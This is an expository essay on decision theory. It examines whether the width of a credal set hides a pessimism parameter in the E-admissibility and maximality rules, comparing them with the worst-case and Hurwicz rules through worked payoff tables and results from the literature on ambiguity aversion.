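# Does the width of a credal set hide a pessimism parameter in E-admissibility and maximality?

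## Credal sets, value hypotheses and rules that return several options

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between options without knowing what each will bring. The standard rule, maximising expected utility, uses a probability distribution over possible states of the world and a utility function that assigns a number to how good each outcome would be. Agents often lack grounds for settling on a single distribution or utility function. An agent can then work with a *credal set*, the set of probability distributions it treats as admissible, or with a list of *value hypotheses*, each a candidate utility function for what is truly worth pursuing.

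When the members of such a set disagree about which option is best, expected utility no longer settles the choice. Some of the rules proposed for this situation need a parameter for how much weight the worst case gets. E-admissibility and maximality need no such parameter. They return every option that passes a test and leave the choice among those options open. However, someone must still decide how wide to make the set, and that decision might reintroduce pessimism without anyone stating it.

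### Why an agent might hold a set

With one distribution p and one utility function u, the expected value of an option a is

V(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s),

where the sum runs over all states s. The agent takes the option with the highest V. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, tries this on an agent who knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, another pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The bet on tails has the highest expected value if the probability of heads is below 2/5, the bet on heads if it is above 2/3, and the third bet in between. All three ranges overlap with what the agent knows. The agent could pick a number from the interval and maximise, but the number would be arbitrary and it would decide the matter.

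One argument for keeping the whole interval is that it can reflect how much evidence there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses with an untossed coin of unknown bias. A single distribution would probably give heads 0.5 in both cases. Sets can tell the cases apart, with the single value 0.5 for the tested coin and everything from 0 to 1 for the untested one. Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference shows up in how opinions change, since one more head hardly moves an opinion based on a hundred tosses but moves an opinion about the untested coin a good deal. That is true, but as the encyclopedia points out, it does not justify a preference for betting on the tested coin.

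An agent can refuse to name a number without being confused. Isaac Levi, the philosopher who developed E-admissibility, held that an agent may clearly judge that its evidence would make any one number arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* traces this view to his 1985 work.

Utilities can be unsettled in the same way. Weirich argues in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that if an agent lacks the relevant experience, a utility can stay imprecise however long the agent reflects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when committee members differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, no single compromise pair of a distribution and a utility function will respect every preference they share. A set of such pairs can represent their disagreement.

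Writers differ on what membership in the set means. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) treats the members as candidates for a true but unknown distribution. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, calls that case imprecision and separates it from indeterminacy, where the agent knows what it believes and has not ruled out any distribution in the set. Only an agent with imprecise probabilities ought to choose, across all its decisions, in a way that some single distribution could explain. Value hypotheses are candidates for what is truly worth pursuing, so they fit the first reading, on which one member is right, though the formulas for the rules are the same on either reading.

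### Members, mixtures and width

M is the set, m is one of its members, and V(a, m) is the expected value of option a under m. A member can be a distribution, with the utility function held fixed, or a value hypothesis, with the distribution held fixed. Levi lets both vary, pairing every permissible distribution with every permissible utility function.

A *mixture* is a weighted average of members, such as half of one distribution and half of another. Levi requires credal sets to be convex, which means that they contain all their mixtures. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022) drop this requirement in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, and *The shape of incomplete preferences* arrives at sets of probability and utility pairs that are not convex. Averaging can destroy a property that every member shares. Suppose two distributions both treat the events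 X and Y as independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Their even mixture gives each event a probability of 1/2, but the probability that both occur is 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence requires. An agent who is sure that the events are independent therefore has grounds to leave that mixture out.

The *width* of a set is how much it admits. For a probability interval, width is the interval's length, so Troffaes's coin has a width of 0.42 and the untested coin a width of 1. For a list of value hypotheses, width depends on which hypotheses are on the list as well as how many, so no single number captures it. One list is clearly wider than another only when it contains all of the other's hypotheses and at least one more. Adding any new hypothesis while keeping the old ones therefore widens the list.

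### Four rules on one payoff table

A hypothetical river authority can build a dam to the original plan, modify the plan, or leave the river alone. It considers four value hypotheses. The table gives the expected value of each action under each hypothesis, using the same probabilities throughout.

| Action | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 10 | 1 | −20 | 12 |
| Modify | 7 | 5 | 1 | −8 |
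| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose for now that the authority admits only u1 and u2. (Admitting u3 or u4 would widen the list and could change the verdicts.) The *lower expectation* of an option is its smallest expected value across the set, and the *upper expectation* is its largest:

Low(a) = the minimum of V(a, m) over all m in M

Up(a) = the maximum of V(a, m) over all m in M

Build runs from 1 to 10, Modify from 5 to 7, and Leave stays at 0.

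The *worst-case rule* is to choose the option with the highest Low(a), which here is Modify, at 5. The rule is also called Gamma-maximin or maxmin expected utility, and its usual source is Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 paper, "Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior". Troffaes compares it to a game against nature in which nature picks the distribution that hurts the agent most.

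The Hurwicz rule, after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, blends the two ends of the range. It gives each option the score

H(a) = α · Low(a) + (1 − α) · Up(a)

and selects the highest. The *Hurwicz weight* α lies between 0 and 1 and is always the weight on the worst case here, which is also how Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, write the formula; some authors attach the letter to the best case instead. At α = 1 the rule coincides with the worst-case rule, and at α = 0 only the best case counts. Build scores 10 − 9α and Modify 7 − 2α, so the choice switches from Build to Modify as α passes 3/7, or about 0.43. Two agents with identical beliefs and identical value hypotheses can therefore part ways over α alone.

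An option is *E-admissible* if it is best in expectation under at least one member of the set:

there is an m in M such that V(a, m) ≥ V(b, m) for every option b.

Build is best under u1 and Modify under u2, so both are E-admissible. Leave is best under neither. Troffaes credits the idea to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good and to Levi, who named the rule and set it out in works from the 1970s onwards.

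An option is *maximal* if no single alternative beats it under every member of the set:

there is no option b such that V(b, m) > V(a, m) for every m in M.

Modify does not beat Build under u1, and Build does not beat Modify under u2, so the rule keeps both. It rejects Leave, which loses to Modify under both hypotheses. The term "maximality" comes from Amartya Sen's 1970 work on social choice, and the statistician Peter Walley adopted the rule for sets of probabilities in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991).

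On this table, the worst-case rule picks Modify, while E-admissibility and maximality each permit Build and Modify. Only the worst-case rule requires the two hypotheses to share a scale, because the authority must compare a 5 under u2 with a 7 under u1 to find a lower expectation. Multiplying every number under u2 by ten does not change how u2 orders the options, or gambles over them, but the lower expectations become 10 for Build and 7 for Modify, so the worst-case rule now picks Build. E-admissibility and maximality still permit the same two actions, because they compare options within each hypothesis on the list. The problem does not arise for probability intervals with a single utility function, but it is serious for value hypotheses, because someone has to supply the common scale before anyone can identify the worst case.

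### Where E-admissibility and maximality differ

E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are two options, but they can disagree when there are three or more. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show this with two states and three options. Option f yields 1 in one state and 0 in the other, g yields the reverse, and h yields 0.4 in both. The probability of each state lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst-case rule picks h, since the expected values of f and g could each be as low as 0.25. Only f and g are E-admissible, because at every probability at least one of them has an expected value of 0.5 or more, which is higher than h's. All three options are maximal, because none of them beats another at every probability in the interval.

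Troffaes proves that every E-admissible option is maximal, but not every maximal option is E-admissible. The most cautious option, which the worst-case rule picks, is always maximal but may not be E-admissible, as in the case of h. Troffaes also proves that the option with the highest upper expectation is always E-admissible.

Levi thinks maximality is wrong to permit options that E-admissibility excludes. He compares two versions of a gamble in which any probability is admissible. In the original version, G1 wins 55 in one state and loses 45 in the other, G2 does the reverse, and R pays nothing. Whatever the probability, at least one of the two gambles has an expected value of 5 or more, so R is never best. In the altered version, each gamble pays 10 less, winning 45 or losing 55. At even odds both gambles now lose 5 on average, so R is best. E-admissibility therefore excludes R in the original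 version and allows it in the altered one. Maximality permits all three options in both versions, because it excludes an option only if another has a higher expected value at every admissible probability, and none does here. Levi objects that this ignores information about how much better one option is than another. He also argues that nobody should choose an option that is best on no admissible view, just as nobody should accept a proposition already ruled out as impossible.

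On Levi's view, an agent facing the original gamble may choose R when the only alternative is G1, or when the only alternative is G2, but is not permitted to choose R when both are available. Maximality avoids this odd result. Levi accepts it as a natural result of indeterminate probabilities, since choosing R in a pair never committed the agent to ranking R above the other option.

The dispute would shrink if agents could always randomise. A coin flip between f and g is worth 0.5 in either state, so it beats h outright. When every such lottery is an option and the credal set is closed and convex, E-admissibility and maximality coincide. Walley thinks it reasonable to assume that these lotteries are available. Levi answers that such cases are exceptional, and that if the assumption always held, no rational agent could face a choice between just two options. That seems right for the river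 authority, which cannot sensibly decide about a dam by tossing a coin.

Adding mixtures of a set's members is different from allowing lotteries over options, and of the four rules only E-admissibility can give different results when mixtures are added. A mixture's expected value always lies between the smallest and largest expected values of the members, so lower and upper expectations stay the same. Maximality does not change either, because an option that beats another under every member also beats it under every mixture of them. E-admissibility can change, as in Levi's altered gamble when the set contains only two distributions, each giving probability 1 to a different state. G1 is best under one and G2 under the other, so R is not E-admissible, but it becomes E-admissible when the even mixture is added. In the dam table, adding mixtures of u1 and u2 makes no difference, because Modify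 beats Leave under both hypotheses and therefore under any mixture of them.

### Rules that rank and rules that leave options open

Kikuti and colleagues sort the rules by whether they can end in indecision. The worst-case rule and the Hurwicz rule score every option and rank them all. E-admissibility and maximality are set-valued. They return a *permissible set*, the options that the rule leaves open, which may have several members. Kikuti and colleagues noted in 2010 that practical work with sets of probabilities had mostly used rules that rank. Both kinds now appear together in machine learning. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), for example, lists the worst-case rule, maximality and E-admissibility as ways to decide which labels a classifier should retain.

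A ranking has the advantage that an option's score can be reused when the alternatives change. Schervish and colleagues observe that the worst-case rule gives an option the same score whatever the alternatives are, whereas whether an option is E-admissible depends on the alternatives, and no fixed ordering of options can reproduce the results. However, the worst-case ranking violates the independence principle of expected utility theory, which requires a preference between two options to hold when the agent mixes each with the same third option.

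Decadt and colleagues interpret a permissible set as the options that remain after rejection, when the agent has grounds to discard the others but too little information to choose among those left, so the set should not be read as a tie. The standard test for a tie is to improve one option slightly. Adding 0.5 to the value of Build under both hypotheses gives 10.5 and 1.5. If Build and Modify had been equally good, this would settle the choice, as it does under the Hurwicz rule with α = 3/7. Under E-admissibility and maximality, the authority may still choose either.

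An agent that has to act, or an analyst who wants a single figure, needs more than a set of options. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), which studies what new evidence is worth to a decision-maker, finds that set-valued rules need an additional convention for selecting or reporting before they yield one number. For selection, Levi suggests a security rule, which takes the E-admissible option with the best worst case, but he does not make it compulsory.

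These rules can differ only when the credal set has more than one member. Schervish and colleagues note that with a single member, the worst-case rule, E-admissibility and maximality all agree with expected utility. The Hurwicz rule does too, since the lower and upper expectations are then equal. With more members, α is an explicit, adjustable degree of caution. Raising it lowers an option's score in proportion to the gap between its upper and lower expectations, and doesn't affect an option with a constant value. α is a *pessimism parameter*, meaning a setting that, when raised, can only move choice from options whose expected value varies across the set towards options whose expected value does not.

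E-admissibility and maximality have no pessimism parameter α, but both require a set, and their formulas don't specify how wide it should be. According to *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), the width of existing credal predictors in machine learning depends on their training procedure. The river authority would have to judge whether u3 and u4 belong on its list. Does widening the set have the same effect as raising α?

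## The charge of hidden pessimism, and the worst-case rules for which it holds

Under the worst-case rule, widening the credal set has much the same effect as raising α under the Hurwicz rule. A critic can therefore charge that E-admissibility and maximality also hide a pessimism parameter in the width of the set, since they use a credal set too. Testing this charge requires a definition of a pessimism parameter that is precise enough to apply to width.

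Let c be an option with the same expected value under every member of the set, and f an option whose expected value varies. A pessimism parameter, such as α, is a setting that, when raised, never switches the choice from c to f and sometimes switches it from f to c. When the setting is width, c must have the same expected value under every member of the widest set being compared, because an option can be constant on a narrow set and vary on a wider one. The definition does not restrict choices between two options that both vary.

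The charge then runs as follows:

1. Under worst-case rules, width works as a pessimism parameter.
2. E-admissibility and maximality also need a set of some width.
3. Evidence does not fix that width, so someone has to choose it.
4. These rules have therefore moved the pessimism setting into the choice of a set, and have not removed it.

The first premise is mathematical, and most of it follows from how minima behave.

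### What a larger set does to the worst case

Widening a credal set can lower an option's lower expectation, which is its smallest expected value across the set, but cannot raise it. A constant option's lower expectation stays the same. So if a constant option c ranks above an option f under the worst-case rule for one set, c also ranks above f for every set that contains that one.

Suppose an agent who follows the worst-case rule can have 4 for certain or a ticket that pays 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. If the agent puts the probability of heads between 0.45 and 0.55, the ticket's lower expectation is 4.5 and the agent takes the ticket. If the agent widens the interval to that of Troffaes's coin, which is 0.28 to 0.70, the ticket's lower expectation drops to 2.8 and the agent takes the certain 4. Widening the interval further cannot raise the ticket's lower expectation,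 so the agent would still take the 4.

The argument works only when one set contains the other, because a longer interval is not always more pessimistic. An interval from 0.4 to 0.8 is four times as long as one from 0.1 to 0.2, but the ticket's lower expectation is 4 under the longer interval and 1 under the shorter one.

In the dam table from the previous section, when the value hypotheses are u1 and u2, the worst-case rule picks Modify, which has a lower expectation of 5. With all four hypotheses, the lower expectations are −20 for Build, −8 for Modify and 0 for Leave, so the rule picks Leave, the constant option. Adding only u4 to the original pair gives Build a lower expectation of 1 and Modify one of −8, so the rule switches from Modify to Build. Raising α on the original pair moves the choice in the opposite direction, from Build to Modify. The definition allows this because neither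 option is constant, but widening the list is therefore not equivalent to raising α, even under the worst-case rule.

Value hypotheses raise a further complication because a utility function has no natural zero. Subtracting a constant from every number under u3, for example, does not change how u3 ranks options and gambles. Leave is the constant option because the table gives it a value of 0 under every hypothesis. If the authority instead measures everything relative to Build, then Build is constant at 0, while the lower expectations across the four hypotheses are −20 for Modify and −12 for Leave. The worst-case rule now picks Build. Widening a list of value hypotheses does favour the constant option under the worst-case rule, but which option is constant can depend on where the zero is set for each hypothesis. Like the need for a common scale, this problem does not arise for probabilities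 with a single utility function.

### A larger set as greater aversion to ambiguity

Economists call a reluctance to rely on options whose probabilities are unclear *ambiguity aversion*. Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997), in *Ambiguity Made Precise*, define it by comparing agents. They start from the idea that a second agent is more averse than a first if it prefers a constant option to an uncertain one whenever the first does. This is close to the definition of a pessimism parameter above, but it compares two agents instead of two settings.

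This comparison alone can fail to separate ambiguity from ordinary risk. In Ghirardato and Marinacci's example, two agents face an urn of black and red balls, and both give each colour a probability of 1/2. One values money at face value and the other by its square root. The second agent turns down more bets, but neither is responding to the urn's unknown composition. Ghirardato and Marinacci therefore add a condition that ensures both agents have the same utility function, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

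Given this condition, they prove that if two agents both follow the worst-case rule, the second is more ambiguity averse than the first exactly when the second agent's set contains the first's. The argument about minima shows that containment implies greater aversion. For the converse, suppose that the first agent admits a distribution p that the second does not. Since the sets are closed and convex, some option has a lower expected value under p than under any distribution the second agent admits. The first agent would prefer a constant payment between those values to the option, but the second would prefer the option, so the second agent is not more averse.

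The effect also appears in trading. Ghirardato and Marinacci (1999), in *An Outline of a Comparative Foundation to Ambiguity Aversion*, extend a result by James Dow and Sergio Werlang about an agent who can hold money or trade an uncertain asset. The agent may neither buy nor sell short over a range of prices, and this range grows as the agent becomes more ambiguity averse. Suppose an asset pays 10 if a firm succeeds and nothing otherwise. A worst-case agent who values money at face value and puts the probability of success between 0.45 and 0.55 buys below 4.5, sells short above 5.5 and does nothing in between. With an interval from 0.28 to 0.70, the agent does nothing between 2.8 and 7.

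It is less clear that a larger set shows a more pessimistic attitude. In *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002) treat the set as the ambiguity an agent perceives and separate it from how the agent reacts. They call a preference for f over g unambiguous if it still holds when both options are mixed, in the same proportions, with any third option. A set of distributions represents these preferences, with f unambiguously preferred to g when its expected utility is at least as high under every member. For an agent who follows the worst-case rule, this is the set over which the rule minimizes expected utility. Given that set, no attitude could be more averse to ambiguity than looking only at the worst member. On this reading, two worst-case agents with different sets are both as averse as possible and differ only in how much ambiguity they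 perceive.

This reading is compatible with the first premise, which concerns how width affects choices, not why the agent has a wide set. But it weakens the suggestion that width conceals an attitude. Someone who widens an interval because there is little evidence may have no wish to be cautious, even if the worst-case rule then leads them to choose cautiously. However, choices alone may not show whether width reflects perceived ambiguity or an attitude toward it. Ghirardato and colleagues acknowledge that an agent who notices ambiguity and ignores it behaves like one who perceives none, so their method assigns both agents a set with a single member.

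### Width as a weight on the worst outcome

One common way of building a credal set makes width and pessimism the same number. An agent starts with a reference distribution p0 but allows that, with weight ε, any other distribution might take its place. The set then contains every mixture

(1 − ε) · p0 + ε · q,

where q can be any distribution at all. Statisticians call this *contamination*. Expected value is linear in probabilities, so the expected value of an option a under such a mixture is

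(1 − ε) · V(a, p0) + ε · V(a, q).

Only the second term depends on q. It is smallest when q puts all its probability on the state in which a turns out worst. Therefore

Low(a) = (1 − ε) · V(a, p0) + ε · (the lowest u(a, s) over all states s).

Under the worst-case rule, ε is both the weight on the worst outcome and the width of the set. If an event that could go either way has probability p under the reference distribution p0, its probability in the set ranges from (1 − ε)p to (1 − ε)p + ε, an interval of length ε. For a coin with a reference probability of 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the ticket that pays 10 on heads has a lower expectation of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4. At ε = 0 the rule is expected utility with p0, and at ε = 1 it depends only on the worst outcome. No example supports the critic better, because choosing ε means choosing a degree of pessimism.

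A similar formula can arise without anyone picking a degree of pessimism. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment uses an urn of 90 balls, with 30 red and 60 of two other colours, here green and blue, in unknown proportions. Ravanelli and Svindland (2017), in *Ambiguity sensitive preferences in Ellsberg Frameworks*, give a general expression for agents who admit every distribution consistent with what they know about such urns. For a worst-case agent facing Ellsberg's urn, an option's score is 1/3 of its utility on red plus 2/3 of its utility on whichever of green and blue is worse. The 2/3 weight comes from the description of the urn, and the agent's pessimism lies in applying it to the worse of the two colours.

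Applying the Hurwicz rule to a contaminated set separates the two settings. The score becomes

(1 − ε) · V(a, p0) + εα · (worst outcome) + ε(1 − α) · (best outcome).

Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, describe a model of this form, known as neo-additive, which blends an option's expected utility with its worst and best outcomes. The weight on the worst outcome is the product of the width ε and α, so doubling ε and halving α leaves it unchanged but increases the weight on the best outcome. For example, moving from ε = 0.2 and α = 0.8 to ε = 0.4 and α = 0.4 keeps the weight on the worst outcome at 0.16 but raises the weight on the best from 0.04 to 0.24.

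Width is not in general a pessimism parameter under the Hurwicz rule, because the rule gives the best outcome some weight whenever α is below 1. Suppose α = 0.8 and the probability of heads lies between 0.45 and 0.55. The ticket scores 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 4.7, so the agent prefers a certain 5. Widening the interval upwards to 0.95 raises the ticket's score to 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 9.5 = 5.5, so the agent now prefers the ticket.

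*Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences* (Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues, 2022) models the evaluation of an option as a game between two players called Optimism and Pessimism. Optimism first chooses one set of distributions from a collection, and Pessimism then chooses the distribution in that set that is worst for the option. The worst-case rule is the extreme case in which the collection contains only one set, so Optimism has no choice. Widening that set gives Pessimism more distributions to choose from without giving Optimism any choice.

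### Exchanging width for α

For some problems, lowering α has exactly the same effect as narrowing the set under the pure worst-case rule. Ravanelli and Svindland prove this for two states with unknown probabilities. Suppose an urn holds only green and blue balls and the proportion of green, q, lies between a and b. An option worth x on green and y on blue has the expected value

y + q · (x − y).

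This is a straight line in q, so its smallest and largest values lie at the ends of the interval. If x is greater than y, the smallest value is at a and the largest at b, and the Hurwicz score equals the expected value at the single proportion

c = αa + (1 − α)b.

If y is greater than x, the ends change places and the score equals the expected value at

d = αb + (1 − α)a.

When α is above 1/2, c is below d. An option that does better on green has its lowest expected value on the interval from c to d at c, and an option that does better on blue has its lowest at d. The Hurwicz rule on [a, b] is therefore the worst-case rule on [c, d]. The two intervals have the same midpoint, and since

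d − c = (2α − 1) · (b − a),

the exchange multiplies the half-width by 2α − 1.

For example, let α = 0.8 and let the proportion of green lie between 0.25 and 0.75. Then c = 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35 and d = 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. The half-width shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15, which is 0.6 times as large. A ticket that pays 10 on green has a Hurwicz score of 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 3.5 on the original interval, and its lower expectation on [0.35, 0.65] is also 3.5. Other combinations produce the same choices:

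| Hurwicz weight α | Interval for green | Half-width | Score of the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.15 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.125 to 0.875 | 0.375 | 3.5 |
| 0.65 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

An observer could not tell from these agents' choices alone whether an agent was completely pessimistic about a narrow interval or mildly pessimistic about a wide one. This is still true if the urn also contains colours with known proportions, as long as only two colours have unknown proportions. Ravanelli and Svindland point out that laboratory studies with such urns could have reported differences in width instead of differences in α.

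At α = 1/2, the interval shrinks to its midpoint and the agent maximises expected utility. Below 1/2, the Hurwicz rule is equivalent to a best-case rule on a smaller interval. Widening an interval around its midpoint then makes uncertain options more attractive, so it represents optimism rather than the pessimism it represents when α is above 1/2.

### Why the exchange fails with three or more ambiguous states

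The law holds because an interval is symmetric about its midpoint. For any option, moving from the midpoint to the worst end loses as much expected value as moving to the best end gains. If r is the size of that loss, the Hurwicz score is the expected value at the midpoint minus (2α − 1) · r. Changing α and stretching the interval about its midpoint both only rescale the subtracted term, so one can replace the other.

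The same reasoning covers any set that is symmetric about a central distribution, however many states there are. Ravanelli and Svindland give a family of cases with three or more ambiguous states in which the exchange still works. In these cases, the probabilities of all but one of the ambiguous states vary independently, each within its own interval, and the last state gets the remaining probability. With three colours, for example, the probabilities of green and blue might each lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, with yellow making up the rest.

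Most sets are not symmetric. If any mix of green, blue and yellow is possible, the set of distributions is a triangle with the even distribution at its centre. From the centre, the probability of green can fall by 1/3 but rise by 2/3. An option that pays on green can therefore gain twice as much as it can lose, while the reverse holds for an option that pays on anything except green, so no single rescaling can replace α for both.

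Ravanelli and Svindland demonstrate the failure with an agent who spreads a bet. One option pays 1, 4 and 2 on the three colours, another pays 1, 2 and 6, and their average pays 1, 3 and 4. Suppose the agent values money at face value, admits every distribution and has α = 0.8. An option's score is then 0.8 times its lowest payment plus 0.2 times its highest, which gives 1.6 for the first option, 2 for the second and 1.6 for the average. Under a worst-case rule, the average of two options is worth at least the average of their separate values, because its lowest expected value cannot be below the average of their lowest expected values. A worst-case rule that matched the agent's scores for the two options would therefore score their average at 1.8 or more, so no set of distributions, whatever its width, makes the rule agree with this agent.

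The number of ambiguous states also changes what a given α means. Consider an agent with α = 0.6 who admits every composition of the urn. A ticket that pays 10 on one colour scores 4, whatever the number of colours. If the colours were equally likely, the ticket would be worth 5 with two colours and 3.33 with three, so the same agent looks cautious in the first case and keen on ambiguity in the second. Ravanelli and Svindland find that when bets on each of l ambiguous colours cost the same, risk-averse agents of this kind avoid betting on one of them only if α is at least (l − 1)/l. The threshold is 2/3 for three colours and 0.95 for twenty. A risk-averse worst-case agent whose set includes the even distribution never places such a bet, whatever the set's width.

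It is therefore a mistake to treat width and α as a single setting outside the symmetric cases. Widening a set under the worst-case rule adds ways for options to do badly, whereas lowering α gives more weight to how well they might do. Ravanelli and Svindland also warn against reading α as an attitude when the agent's set is smaller than the set that describes the uncertainty, because a smaller set can reflect extra information as well as less aversion.

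### From a worst-case rule back to α

Exchanging in the other direction is easier. Siniscalchi (2005), in *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*, proves that a worst-case rule usually has equivalent Hurwicz versions with α below 1 and a larger set. The number of states can be any finite number, but every distribution in the original set must give every state a probability of at least some positive amount δ. The proof takes two members p and p′ and pushes p away from p′, to the distribution

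q = (αp − (1 − α)p′) / (2α − 1).

Pushing p′ away from p in the same way gives q′. The mixture with weight α on q and 1 − α on q′ is p again. The larger set consists of these pushed-out distributions, and for any option, the Hurwicz blend of its worst and best values across the larger set equals its worst value across the original. The lower limit δ ensures that the pushing produces no negative probabilities when α is above 1 − δ. For the interval from 0.35 to 0.65, δ is 0.35, so any α above 0.65 works. This matches the table of equivalent agents, where the interval reaches its full length at 0.65.

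Siniscalchi also shows that the set can shrink instead. If a set is symmetric, an arbitrarily small version of it can give the same choices, provided the weight on the worst case can exceed 1, which he informally calls "hyper-pessimism". For example, halving the width of the interval [0.35, 0.65] around its midpoint gives [0.425, 0.575]. With a weight of 1.5 on the worst case and −0.5 on the best, the ticket scores 1.5 × 4.25 − 0.5 × 5.75, which is again 3.5. A narrow set therefore does not prove a mild attitude unless the weight is also restricted.

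Frick and colleagues describe exactly which pairs of a weight α and a set lead to the same choices, for any number of states. Leaving aside α = 1/2 and sets with one member, both weights must lie on the same side of 1/2, and one set must be obtained from the other by pushing its members apart, as in Siniscalchi's proof. If both weights are above 1/2, the lower weight goes with the larger set. How far the members are pushed apart depends only on the two weights, so choices determine the set once α is given, but they do not determine α. Hartmann (2021), who gives axioms for the Hurwicz rule at every α except 1/2, regards this multiplicity as inherent in the model.

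The ambiguity grows if α can differ between options. Xue (2017), in *Preferences with changing ambiguity aversion*, studies agents who may become less averse when the guaranteed part of an option improves. If the weight on the worst case can vary, any set that contains a suitable set is also suitable once the weights are adjusted. Xue also describes agents who always look at the worst case but search a neighbourhood of distributions whose size depends on the option. For one class of preferences, the decline in aversion can be described either as a change of attitude, with a falling weight on the worst case, or as a change of width, with a shrinking neighbourhood.

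Learning can separate agents whose earlier choices were identical. In an example by Frick and colleagues, there are three states and two agents. The first agent has α = 3/4 and a set in which the probability of state 1 runs from 1/6 to 5/6. The second has α = 1 and a set in which it runs from 1/3 to 2/3. In both sets, states 2 and 3 share the remaining probability equally. A ticket that pays 100 in state 1 is worth 33.3 to each agent, and they agree on every other choice too. Both then learn that state 3 has not occurred and update each distribution by Bayes' rule. The first agent's range for state 1 becomes 2/7 to 10/11, and the second's becomes 1/2 to 4/5. The ticket is now worth about 44 to the first agent and 50 to the second. Updating changes the distributions in the set but not α, so the division between width and α can affect later choices even when it doesn't affect current ones.

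Frick and colleagues remove the multiplicity by considering both the choices an agent makes when forced and the comparisons the agent regards as uncontroversial. In an uncontroversial comparison, one option has at least as high an expected utility as the other under every member of the set. These comparisons reveal the set without involving α, and the forced choices then determine α, provided the set has more than one member. One possible way to elicit the uncontroversial comparisons is to charge a small amount for the chance to revise a choice later, since a confident agent has no reason to pay.

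Maximality and E-admissibility both compare options under each member of the credal set. Neither compares them by their lower expectations, so a fall in the lower expectation of f does not by itself lead either rule to reject f in favour of the constant option c. The first premise of the charge is true of the worst-case rule, but the second concerns rules that use the set differently. The charge therefore needs a separate argument that widening the set also moves set-valued rules towards constant options.

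## What a wider set does under E-admissibility and maximality

Under E-admissibility and maximality, widening a credal set can add permissible options but never removes any. Under the worst-case rule, a new member of the credal set can make the agent drop one option in favour of another. This difference counts against the charge of hidden pessimism, which depends on width having the same effect under all of these rules.

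### Why options never drop out

Suppose an agent replaces a set M with a wider set M′ that contains every member of M, while the options and their values under each member stay the same. If option a is E-admissible on M, then there is a member m of M under which a's expected value is at least as high as every other option's. Since m also belongs to M′, a is still E-admissible on M′.

For maximality, suppose that no single alternative beats a under every member of M. Then for each alternative b there is a member m_b under which a does at least as well as b:

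V(a, m_b) ≥ V(b, m_b).

All of these members also belong to M′, so no alternative beats a under every member of M′. E-admissibility requires a single member that supports a against all the alternatives, whereas maximality allows a different member for each alternative. Under either rule, adding members to the set doesn't remove the ones that already support a.

Troffaes counts this as an attraction of both rules, since fewer options stay open as an agent's beliefs become more determinate. He notes that the worst-case rule lacks the property and usually selects a single option even when the agent knows nothing. His coin example, part of which appeared at the start, has six bets in all:

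| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 |

Troffaes works out the verdicts for a probability of heads between 0.28 and 0.70. The same formulas give the verdicts for a narrower interval and for complete ignorance:

| Probability of heads | Worst-case choice | E-admissible | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|
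| 0.45 to 0.55 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.28 to 0.70 | 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| 0 to 1 | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | all six |

On the narrow interval, every rule selects bet 3. On Troffaes's interval, the worst-case rule switches to bet 5, which guarantees 2.35, because bet 3 is worth only 2.28 if the probability of heads is 0.28. E-admissibility and maximality both still permit bet 3. At full width, bet 6 becomes E-admissible because it is the best bet when the probability of heads is above 3/4. Bet 6 is also the only bet that can lose money, so widening the set here admits the option a cautious agent would refuse first.

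An agent might want a rule to behave this way. In *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities*, Carranza Alarcón and Destercke (2022) use both rules for classifiers that may return several predictions instead of one. They point out that the returned predictions always include the best one, whichever distribution in the set is true. A wider set extends that guarantee to more distributions but makes the list of predictions longer.

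### A risky option against a constant one

With two options, E-admissibility and maximality agree, so a single test covers both. Let c be a constant option worth k, and let f be an option whose expected value varies across the set. There are three possible verdicts:

- only f is permissible if Low(f) > k;
- only c is permissible if Up(f) < k;
- both are permissible if k lies between Low(f) and Up(f), or equals one of them.

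Widening the set can lower Low(f) and raise Up(f), but never the reverse. It can therefore turn "only f" or "only c" into "either", and no other change is possible.

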